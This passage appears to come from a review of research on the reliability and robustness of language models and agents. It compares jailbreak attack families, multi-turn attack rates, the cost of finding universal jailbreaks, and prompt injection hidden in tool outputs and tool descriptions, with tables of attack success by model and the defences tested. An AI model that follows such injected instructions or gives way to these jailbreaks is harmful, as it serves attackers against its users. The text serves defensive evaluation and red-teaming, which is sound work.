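The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. The mean leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, which would raise almost any average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. The safety score still has to be interpreted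 carefully, because an agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The researchers dropped 24 other airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases, random tool faults and altered data formats.

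Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but agents still often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

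The two trends are hard to compare because a weak agent can already have a high reliability score. On *Robustness on GAIA*, the Princeton project's public results page, accuracy ranges from 20% to 75% across 12 agents, but reliability ranges only from 0.70 to 0.82. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, which leaves less room for reliability to rise.

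Most models handled tool faults and new formats well. They differed most on paraphrases, with prompt robustness scores from 0.60 to 0.94 on the results page. The program injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the test was milder than that rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls.

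### Does robustness just follow competence?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it masters the task, so separate robustness tests deserve less attention. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that varied the wording, examples, temperature and stray characters. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which all 24 answers agreed.

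Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, an easy test of judging whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95% to 97%, and all 24 versions of a question got the same answer in 81% to 94% of cases. High accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement, because if errors fell at random, a model with 95% accuracy would be right in all 24 versions only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴).

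Part of the relationship between accuracy and robustness is still arithmetic. Two versions that are each 95% correct can disagree on at most 10% of questions, while two that are each 50% correct can disagree on all of them. The 92.4% also comes from comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones. A buyer normally compares models on a single task, where the link can be weak. On BoolQ, the reading test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%.

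Agents provide similar counterexamples. In Xu and colleagues' study, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, but under perturbation Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. Across the ten models, more capable ones tended to lose less, but the trend was not significant. The Princeton results partly support the competence argument, because the six most accurate of the 12 agents are also the six most robust. Among those six, however, the least accurate agent is the most robust.

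Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection is correct only for a perfectly accurate model. Of two imperfect agents with equal accuracy, one may fail the same known tasks every time while the other fails different tasks on each run, and only the first can be deployed safely with those tasks excluded. They also found that robustness on GAIA was largely unrelated to task difficulty. This is consistent with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results because the two groups define robustness differently. For example, a model that gets a different half of the questions right in every version has a clamped ratio of 1, but there may be no questions on which all its answers agree.

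Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that types of perturbation are largely interchangeable sources of noise, since the type had little effect on performance. But the average effect would also be small if each model had a different weak point. If padding lowered one model's score by ten points and typos lowered another's by ten, the two changes would look equally harmful on average. The padding losses in *Brittlebench*, which range from 0.8 to 21.6 points, are hard to reconcile with interchangeable noise. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models or tools, so their study does not bear on the agent results.

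### How much comes from rigid scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that many models gave the right answer in a form the scoring program did not recognise. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, phrasing each task in 12 ways, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a model judge that was given the correct answer. The usual method for multiple-choice questions uses only the probability the model assigns to each option.

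On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, four open models had an average rank correlation between phrasings of 0.30 under the usual scoring and 0.92 when a model judge scored the answers. With the judge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 28 points to half a point. On MATH, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, and a careful program can fix it as well as a model judge can.

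Some sensitivity remains even when people do the marking. Human annotators read answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each phrased in all 12 ways. Gemma 2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel in the average. Rankings of the same four open models also remained less stable on GPQA, with a correlation of 0.50 when the judge marked the answers.

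Model judges are themselves sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items with human labels. Each judge saw an item under two differently worded instructions, and also saw the same instruction twice. Subtracting the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings separates the effect of wording from random variation. The differences were:

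| Task | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choosing the better response | −4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −3.4 |

After adjusting for similarity between judges from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they had set.

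These results limit the scoring objection but do not overturn it. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instruction fixed while they reworded the questions, so the judge's sensitivity to its own instruction could not have created the differences they measured. Their judge also had the easier task of comparing an answer with a reference, and a second judge gave nearly the same scores and rankings on ARC-Challenge. This sensitivity is a greater risk when two laboratories word their judges' instructions differently, or ask for ratings on a scale, and then compare results.

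### Which findings survive

Large swings in multiple-choice scores are the least reliable findings, especially where a program requires answers in a fixed form. *Brittlebench* requires an answer letter, so some of the drops in score from padding could be scoring failures. Rescoring the same responses with a method that recognises equivalent answers would show how many. GAIA also requires an exact match, apart from some tidying of the format, which may be one reason paraphrases lower scores more there than on τ-bench.

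Evidence from agents is more reliable when the test checks what the agent did. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an oddly phrased answer cannot count as a failure. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when researchers paraphrased the requests. The losses in *AgentPerturb* are larger and come from missing, redundant or incorrect information. Being good at the unaltered task does not necessarily help an agent handle these problems.

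The evidence that models have different weak points also holds up, but mostly for individual questions and pairs of models. *The Illusion of Robustness*, the study of irrelevant text described earlier, found almost no correlation between the questions on which different models did worse, even though each model's own pattern was reliable. The differences between models that *Brittlebench* and *AgentPerturb* report for whole types of perturbation come mainly from single runs. They give a buyer a reason to test a model with the typos, documents and tool errors its users will produce, but they are too uncertain to replace that test.

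## Whether a profile survives a change of attack type

Typos and tool faults occur by chance, but an attacker who fails with one method can switch to another. A developer who has tested a model against role-play attacks therefore needs to know whether the result also holds for encoded requests and long conversations.

### Why resistance might carry over

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them to prefer helpful and harmless answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) traces jailbreaks to three weaknesses in this process, two of them taken from an earlier paper, *Jailbroken*.

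One weakness is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for helping and for avoiding harm, and an attacker can present a harmful request so that the model favours helping, for example by disguising it as a student's question. Another is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the first stage of training, so a model may interpret a request in an unfamiliar form correctly but fail to refuse it. The last is a lack of robustness. If safety training includes too few examples of a type of harmful request, a small change to the input can turn a refusal into an answer.

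| Attack family | General idea | Weakness it mainly exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model plays a character without the usual rules | Competing objectives |
| Hypothetical framing | The request appears as fiction or speculation | Competing objectives |
| Obfuscation | The request is in code, altered spelling or a rare language | Mismatched generalisation |
| Formal wrapper | The request looks like a program or database query | Mismatched generalisation |
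| Optimised text | A program searches for small changes that prevent refusal | Lack of robustness |
| Multi-turn | The attacker builds up to the request over a conversation | Several |

The last column is approximate because many attacks combine methods. If it is roughly right, resistance should carry over best between attacks that exploit the same weakness. For example, training a model to refuse while playing a character may do little against requests written in cipher.

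Some safeguards work against more types of attack. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that screens prompts by their effect on a model's internal activity. On two small open models, it stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for 11 of 13 attacks. For a multi-turn attack, it stopped only 32% and 46% on the two models, and for an attack that translates the request, 20% and 49%. A developer who had tested the filter only on the other 11 attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection against these two.

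### Evidence for a shared component

Earlier results suggest that part of a model's resistance is general. Scores on AgentHarm and on a separate jailbreak test rose and fell together across models, and answers to harmless requests helped predict ASR.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tests only versions of Llama 3 8B, using five attacks on a model's input and six tampering attacks, which change its internal activity or its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

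The main experiment used 65 model versions trained to forget hazardous biology. The researchers measured how far each attack raised a version's score on a multiple-choice biology test, and three principal components explained 89% of the variation in attack success. In a smaller experiment, they measured compliance with harmful requests in nine versions, most of which had extra training to refuse. Three components explained 96% of the variation there. All 11 attacks had positive weights on the first component, so a version more vulnerable to one attack tended to be more vulnerable to the others.

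The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. An analysis of nine models can yield at most eight components, and three components would explain roughly 70% of the variation in a table of random numbers that size. The 89% figure comes from more models, but 64 of the 65 are snapshots from eight training runs. Neither figure shows that one number is enough to describe a model's robustness, and models from different developers may vary in more ways than versions of one model do.

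Across the 65 models, the five input attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. One likely reason is that an input attack has to get around a model's safeguards, while a tampering attack can remove them by changing the weights. Training may hide knowledge so well that no prompt retrieves it, yet a few steps of further training could still restore it.

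The ranking of two forgetting methods, RMU and representation rerouting, reverses when the type of attack changes. Both methods reduced the biology score from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it to 34% for RMU and 28% for rerouting, so rerouting looks safer against input attacks. But RMU looks safer against tampering, where the best attack raised its score to 57%, compared with 66% for rerouting. The input-attack results matter more for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, and the tampering results for one that anyone can download.

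Tampering can still provide a cautious upper estimate of the danger from input attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack. It also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. But a high estimate can't be used to identify which input attack will work, and Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks in their refusal experiment, which included only nine models.

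### Evidence for separate weaknesses

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a common mechanism inside five small open models. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack will succeed. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

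The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Mistral's model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, was the exception. Attacks also succeeded against it far more often than against the others (a median attack success rate of 26%, against 2% to 10%), so its probes had more examples of successful attacks to learn from.

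These results suggest that attacks work through different internal features, so a detector built from known attacks may miss a new one. They do not show that resistance to one type of attack fails to carry over to another, because two attacks could use different features and still succeed against the same models.

Tables of results by model and attack show directly whether a profile survives a change of attack type. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven open models and five attack families, with 50 prompts for each. The "override" attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions. The figures are the percentage of answers that a judge rated harmful or partly harmful.

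| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 |

Mistral-7B is the weakest model in every column, which fits the idea that some robustness is shared across attack types. Among the other six models, rates range from 18% to 82% under hypothetical framing and from 56% to 64% under obfuscation, where chance could explain the differences. Llama-3-8B resists hypothetical framing much better than Llama-3.2-3B, but that advantage disappears under obfuscation.

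The obfuscation column probably overstates the danger. Fully harmful answers made up only 0.4% to 8.8% of each model's total, so most of the successes were partial. The ranking also depends on the judge. A rule-based judge gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest overall ASR of the seven models, though the model is the second safest by the measure in the table.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used more attacks and some newer models. Its system of AI agents rebuilt 30 published attacks, and the researchers ran them on ten models with a single judge. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for another. The average against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was only 9.1%, and half the attacks never succeeded, but an attack that hides the request in a multi-step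 puzzle succeeded 82% of the time.

The two newer OpenAI models also had different weak points. Formal wrappers succeeded against GPT-5.1 65.2% of the time and against gpt-oss-120b 2.1% of the time. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 never worked on gpt-oss-120b. Some of these differences could come from running each attack with its default settings, which may suit some models better than others. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest.

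The strongest attack also varied among the three Anthropic models in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, though the study tested one of them against only two of the four attack families.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single prompts with longer conversations. The report comes from Cisco, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows nine of the models.

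| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 24.0 | 43.5 | +19.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 | −26.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 34.2 | 88.3 | +54.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 | −34.7 |
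| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 | −34.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but is far more vulnerable in conversation. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.40. It is probably higher across all 15 models, because the four other Claude models did well on both tests.

The two tests used different sets of prompts, so the changes are not due only to the switch to conversation. Greater difficulty alone can't explain them either, because a harder multi-turn test would have raised every model's ASR, and the ASR of all three Amazon models fell. Sampling error is also too small to explain the largest changes, although the multi-turn figures are less precise than the number of attacks suggests because attacks within a conversation are related.

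Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families, including role-play and gradual escalation. The average ASR across models ranged only from 20% to 30% by strategy, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Conley and Chang take this as evidence that developers need separate results for each strategy.

That gap is weak evidence that individual models are more vulnerable to some strategies than to others. The models' overall multi-turn ASRs differ by 80 points, so a gap of about that size would appear within every strategy even if each model were equally vulnerable to all five. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had high ASRs on all five. A change in the models' order from one strategy to the next would be stronger evidence.

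The report proposes three rules:

- Developers should publish ASR by strategy family with every release.
- They should review a release before deployment if ASR rises by more than three points on any of the three most successful prompt techniques or the three weakest content types.
- They should manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points.

The first rule would give buyers part of a profile. The second would produce many false alarms, because its three-point threshold comes from the margin of error for a model's full set of 2,006 prompts. With 200 prompts for one technique and an ASR of 25%, the margin is about six points for each release, and larger for the difference between releases. The third rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR. It would not flag a model that did equally badly on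 both tests, so it can detect uneven profiles but not danger.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, covers the newest models in this comparison. The researchers tested flagship models in June and July 2026. They combined 67 techniques, such as role-play, encoding and false claims of authority, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 designed by an experienced attacker. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas of misuse.

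This differs from average ASR because a model can fail on many individual requests without having a universal jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 had none here, although Franco's automated search succeeded against it about 5% of the time.

The leaderboard also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It assumes an attacker who tries random combinations, discards those that fail on more than half of eight requests, and tests the rest on about 100. The estimate multiplies the price of an attempt by the expected number of attempts, and it increases if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other.

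| Cost in US dollars | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | >14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | >14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 |

Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they give a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding one, if one exists. The limit is the same in every such cell, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is safer. The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which they tested two weeks earlier.

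The five areas rank in nearly the same order of cost for Grok and Gemini, with chemical weapons cheapest and biological weapons most expensive. Most of the variation between areas is therefore common to both models. It may reflect the developers' priorities or the difficulty of the requests.

The judge's errors may also help explain why no universal biological jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini. Human review found that the judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cyber. At a 33% miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak, so the lack of any for these two models is less reassuring than it looks. Jailbreaks could still reach the threshold, since the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

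The expert's combinations were far more effective than random ones. They included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 from twice as many random combinations. But both sets revealed largely the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairs of model and area, the Spearman correlation between the two sets' average attack success rates was 0.93. Some of that correlation arises because Grok was weaker overall, and both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, so the result does not show that the pattern would hold under a new family of attacks.

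Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider especially effective against the most robust models. Their results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cover many combinations of fixed prompts but not the adaptive methods a determined attacker would probably try next.

### How a common factor and ranking inversions can coexist

We can treat a model's ASR under one attack as the sum of the model's overall level, the attack's general strength, and a part specific to that pairing. When two models face the same attack, its general strength cancels out, so their order depends on the gap between their levels and on the specific parts. A large gap usually decides the order, but when the gap is small, the specific parts often decide it.

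The full table from Xu and colleagues covers 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. Differences between the models' averages account for 37% of the variation in ASR, differences between attacks for 26%, and specific pairings of model and attack for the remaining 37%. Each rate appears to come from 200 requests, in which case sampling error explains at most about 4% of the share due to pairings.

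Five of the ten models have average ASRs between 56% and 62%, and three others average between 16% and 24%. The results below compare these models attack by attack.

| Models compared | Gap between averages (points) | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The five weaker models with each other | Under 6 | 61 of 129 comparisons (47%) |
| The five weaker models with the three stronger ones | 33 to 45 | 10 of 195 comparisons (5%) |

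The averages separate weak models from strong ones very well, but they are almost no help in predicting which of two similar models will do better against a particular attack. OpenAI's o1-mini beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 13 attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly equal averages of 23.2% and 23.6%, but Gemini does better on eight attacks and Claude on five. One attack succeeds 1% of the time against Claude and 64% against Gemini, while another succeeds 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27% against Gemini.

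A simple formula gives similar results. If the specific parts are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the chance that an attack reverses the order of two models whose levels differ by *G* is:

chance of reversal = Φ(−*G* / (*σ* × √2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a value falls below a given point. In this table *σ* is about 19 points. A gap of 3 points gives a 46% chance of reversal, and a gap of 39 points gives 7%.

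As with capability scores, the common factor looks weaker when the models are more alike. Across all ten models, the average correlation between pairs of attacks is about 0.46. With the same attacks and judge, it is close to zero among the five weaker models.

Some of the pairings may reflect how much access the attacks had to a model rather than how well it resisted them. The attack with the most extreme results relies on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. It succeeded at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% of the time against the other four, all closed models whose providers may not have supplied those probabilities.

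## Whether a profile survives a change of deployment setting

People rarely use a model in exactly the setting where it was tested. A product may give the model different tools and longer documents, serve users who write in Korean, or run a compressed copy to save money. If such a change raises every model's failure rate by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and a developer only has to adjust the expected failure rates. If it affects some models more than others, the ranking can change. The share of model pairs whose order reverses helps distinguish these cases, since it is zero for two identical rankings and averages 50% for two unrelated ones.

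### Identical text on two injection surfaces

An agent reads a description of each tool before choosing one, and reads the tool's output after calling it. An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in either place. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared these two injection surfaces using 13 models and AgentDojo's four task suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace). For each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they put the same hostile text in either the tool's output or its description. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, so the results do not depend on a language model's judgment.

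Let *D*(*m*) be model *m*'s average ASR over the four suites when the text is in the output, and *S*(*m*) its average when the text is in the description. Models *a* and *b* form a ranking inversion if *D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*) and *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) have different signs. The worst-surface risk of a model on suite *t* is the higher of its two rates:

*R*(*m*, *t*) = max(*D*(*m*, *t*), *S*(*m*, *t*))

A tester who tries only outputs underestimates this risk by *R*(*m*, *t*) − *D*(*m*, *t*), which the researchers average over the suites.

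The order reversed for 35 of the 78 model pairs (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%), so the two rankings are nearly unrelated. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| ASR (%) | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6 | 53.6 |

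Gemini-3-Flash is the second-safest of the 13 models on outputs and the least safe on descriptions. GPT-4.1 is second-worst on outputs and third-best on descriptions.

Some of the 35 reversals are between models with nearly equal scores, where chance could decide the order. But in 18 of the 35, the two models are more than ten points apart on both surfaces. Gemini-3-Flash is in ten of those 18. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) reverse, so these two models do not account for the whole effect.

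The amount of hidden risk is much more concentrated, with most of it in two models. Testing only outputs underestimated worst-surface risk by an average of 9.1 points, but the median was 1.4. The underestimate was 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4, and it averaged 2.1 for the other 11 models. Even those 2.1 points may be partly noise, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. For most models, then, testing outputs gives nearly the right worst case. But Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 were also the only models with an ASR below 10% on outputs, so a buyer looking for a low score would have picked one of the two models whose risk was most underestimated.

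A model can have a low rate on outputs without resisting the attack, because an agent sees a tool's output only if it calls the tool, while it sees the tool's description either way. GPT-5.4 could therefore have scored 0% partly because it seldom called the attacker's tool. That would still protect users in this test, but perhaps not in a product where the agent has to use the tool.

### Predicting the weaker surface

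Sakib and colleagues also tested whether a model's riskier surface stays the same when the task changes. For each model, they found which surface was riskier on average in three suites and predicted that it would also be riskier in the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases. Attacks on the predicted surface succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for attacks on outputs alone and 46.5% for attacks on whichever surface turned out to be riskier.

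Always guessing that outputs are riskier would have been right in 31 of the 52 cases (60%), or 34 (65%) if ties count as correct, compared with 76.9% for the prediction method. The 95% interval for the method runs from 59.6% to 92.3%, so its advantage over this simple guess is uncertain.

The published results for each suite give better evidence of stability. Each model's rate on descriptions minus its rate on outputs has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 between the banking and Slack suites, or 0.80 without Gemini-3-Flash. Seven of the 13 models were weaker on the same surface in all four suites. The prediction failed in every suite for Qwen3-32B, but that model's two averages are within a point of each other, so there was little difference to predict.

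Each model has a profile with two entries, one for outputs and one for descriptions, and the weaker entry is often the same in banking and travel. This is consistent with model rankings changing between surfaces, because the profiles differ from model to model. If the differences between surfaces were only noise, many pairs of models might still switch order, but a model's results in one suite would not predict its weaker surface in another.

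A model's provider is a poor guide to its weaker surface. Predicting the weaker surface using only models from other providers gave an attack success rate of 30.5%, lower than attacking outputs alone. Trying five attacks on both surfaces, then using the surface where more succeeded, worked better. Its success rate was 44.1%, about as good as using results from three other suites.

All the main results come from one template for the hostile text. Models differed more in which attacker goals succeeded against them than in which surface was weaker. In a small replication with four models and four scenarios outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash was again much weaker on descriptions and GPT-4.1 on outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been weaker on outputs in every AgentDojo suite, had an ASR of 25% on outputs and 75% on descriptions. A model's weaker surface can therefore change with the software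 around it, although four scenarios are too few to tell how often this happens.

### Defences on the two surfaces

Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on three of the models in the banking suite. The first repeats the user's request after the tool's output. The second, "spotlighting", puts markers around text from tools so the model can distinguish it from instructions. The third filters out tools before they reach the agent. The last column shows how often the agent completed its user's task when there was no attack.

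| Defence | ASR on outputs (%) | ASR on descriptions (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Spotlighting | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Tool filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

Repeating the request removed over 40% of the danger from attacks in outputs but did not help against attacks in descriptions, so a developer who tested only outputs would overestimate its protection. It probably failed on descriptions because, like spotlighting, it deals with text that arrives while the agent is working. The filter stopped every attack in both places, but it also removed tools the agent needed, so the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks.

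### Language

A language could be harder for every model or only for some. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these effects by extending item response theory. They sent the 315 requests in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, to 16 commercial models in ten languages. Most models ran at four sampling settings, which gave 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times. The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is:

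*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*i*) × (*θ*(*j*) + *δ*(*j*, *L*) − *b*(*i*) − *γ*(*L*) − *τ*(*i*, *L*))))

As before, *θ* is the model's ability, here its general tendency to respond safely, while *b* and *a* are the request's difficulty and discrimination. The new term *γ* is the difficulty a language adds for every model, and *δ* is a model's own gain or loss in that language. Unlike *γ*, *δ* can change the models' ranking. The last term, *τ*, covers requests that are unusually hard in one language, sometimes because of a bad translation. For example, one translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up.

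One dimension dominated the MultiJail results. Its eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, so models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' threshold of 3. These results are compatible with the two or three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, because their test suite also covered truthfulness and over-refusal, while models score well on MultiJail mostly by refusing.

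The safety gap between languages still differed from model to model. GPT and Claude models tended to be safer in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models tended to be safer in other languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok. Across those 16, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok misunderstood only about 2% of requests, so poor comprehension does not explain the difference. All four DeepSeek configurations also did worst in English, but DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time overall, so different results on a handful of requests could change which language looks worst.

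Much of the pattern carried over to new languages. When the researchers left out one language and predicted its results from the other nine, the predictions had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Part of that accuracy comes from differences in how hard the requests are rather than in how safe the models are.

In the same study, sampling settings made very little difference to a model's profile. Differences between models, rather than between settings of the same model, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in ability and 97.7% of the variation in language gaps. Verdicts on individual requests changed much more often, which matters to an attacker who can retry.

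Translated requests can miss dangers specific to a country, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum rental deposits. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore built 450 attacks in the local language for each of ten countries, and native speakers checked the underlying requests. The researchers tested ten leading models. Results for six of them in four countries appear below.

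| ASR (%) | US | Spain | South Korea | UAE | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 40.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30.4 | 45.8 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 45.3 | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.0 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 92.0 |

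Differences between the models' averages account for about 90% of the variation in the full table, differences between countries for 4%, and particular model-country pairings for 6%. Even between the US and the UAE, the countries with the lowest and highest average attack success rate (ASR), only eight of the 45 pairs of models switch order. But ASRs in the panel range from 2.8% to 98.8%, and a change of country is unlikely to reverse such large gaps. Models with closer ASRs do switch order. For example, Grok-4.20 is safer than Qwen3.5-397B on the American attacks but far less safe on the Spanish ones.

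General ability explains little of this pattern. Choi and colleagues gave the models 500 exam questions in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy went with lower ASR (correlation −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after they removed each model's and each language's average. So a model that did unusually badly on the Turkish questions, for example, was not unusually vulnerable to Turkish attacks. The remaining differences in accuracy are small, however, and noise in them could hide a modest relationship.

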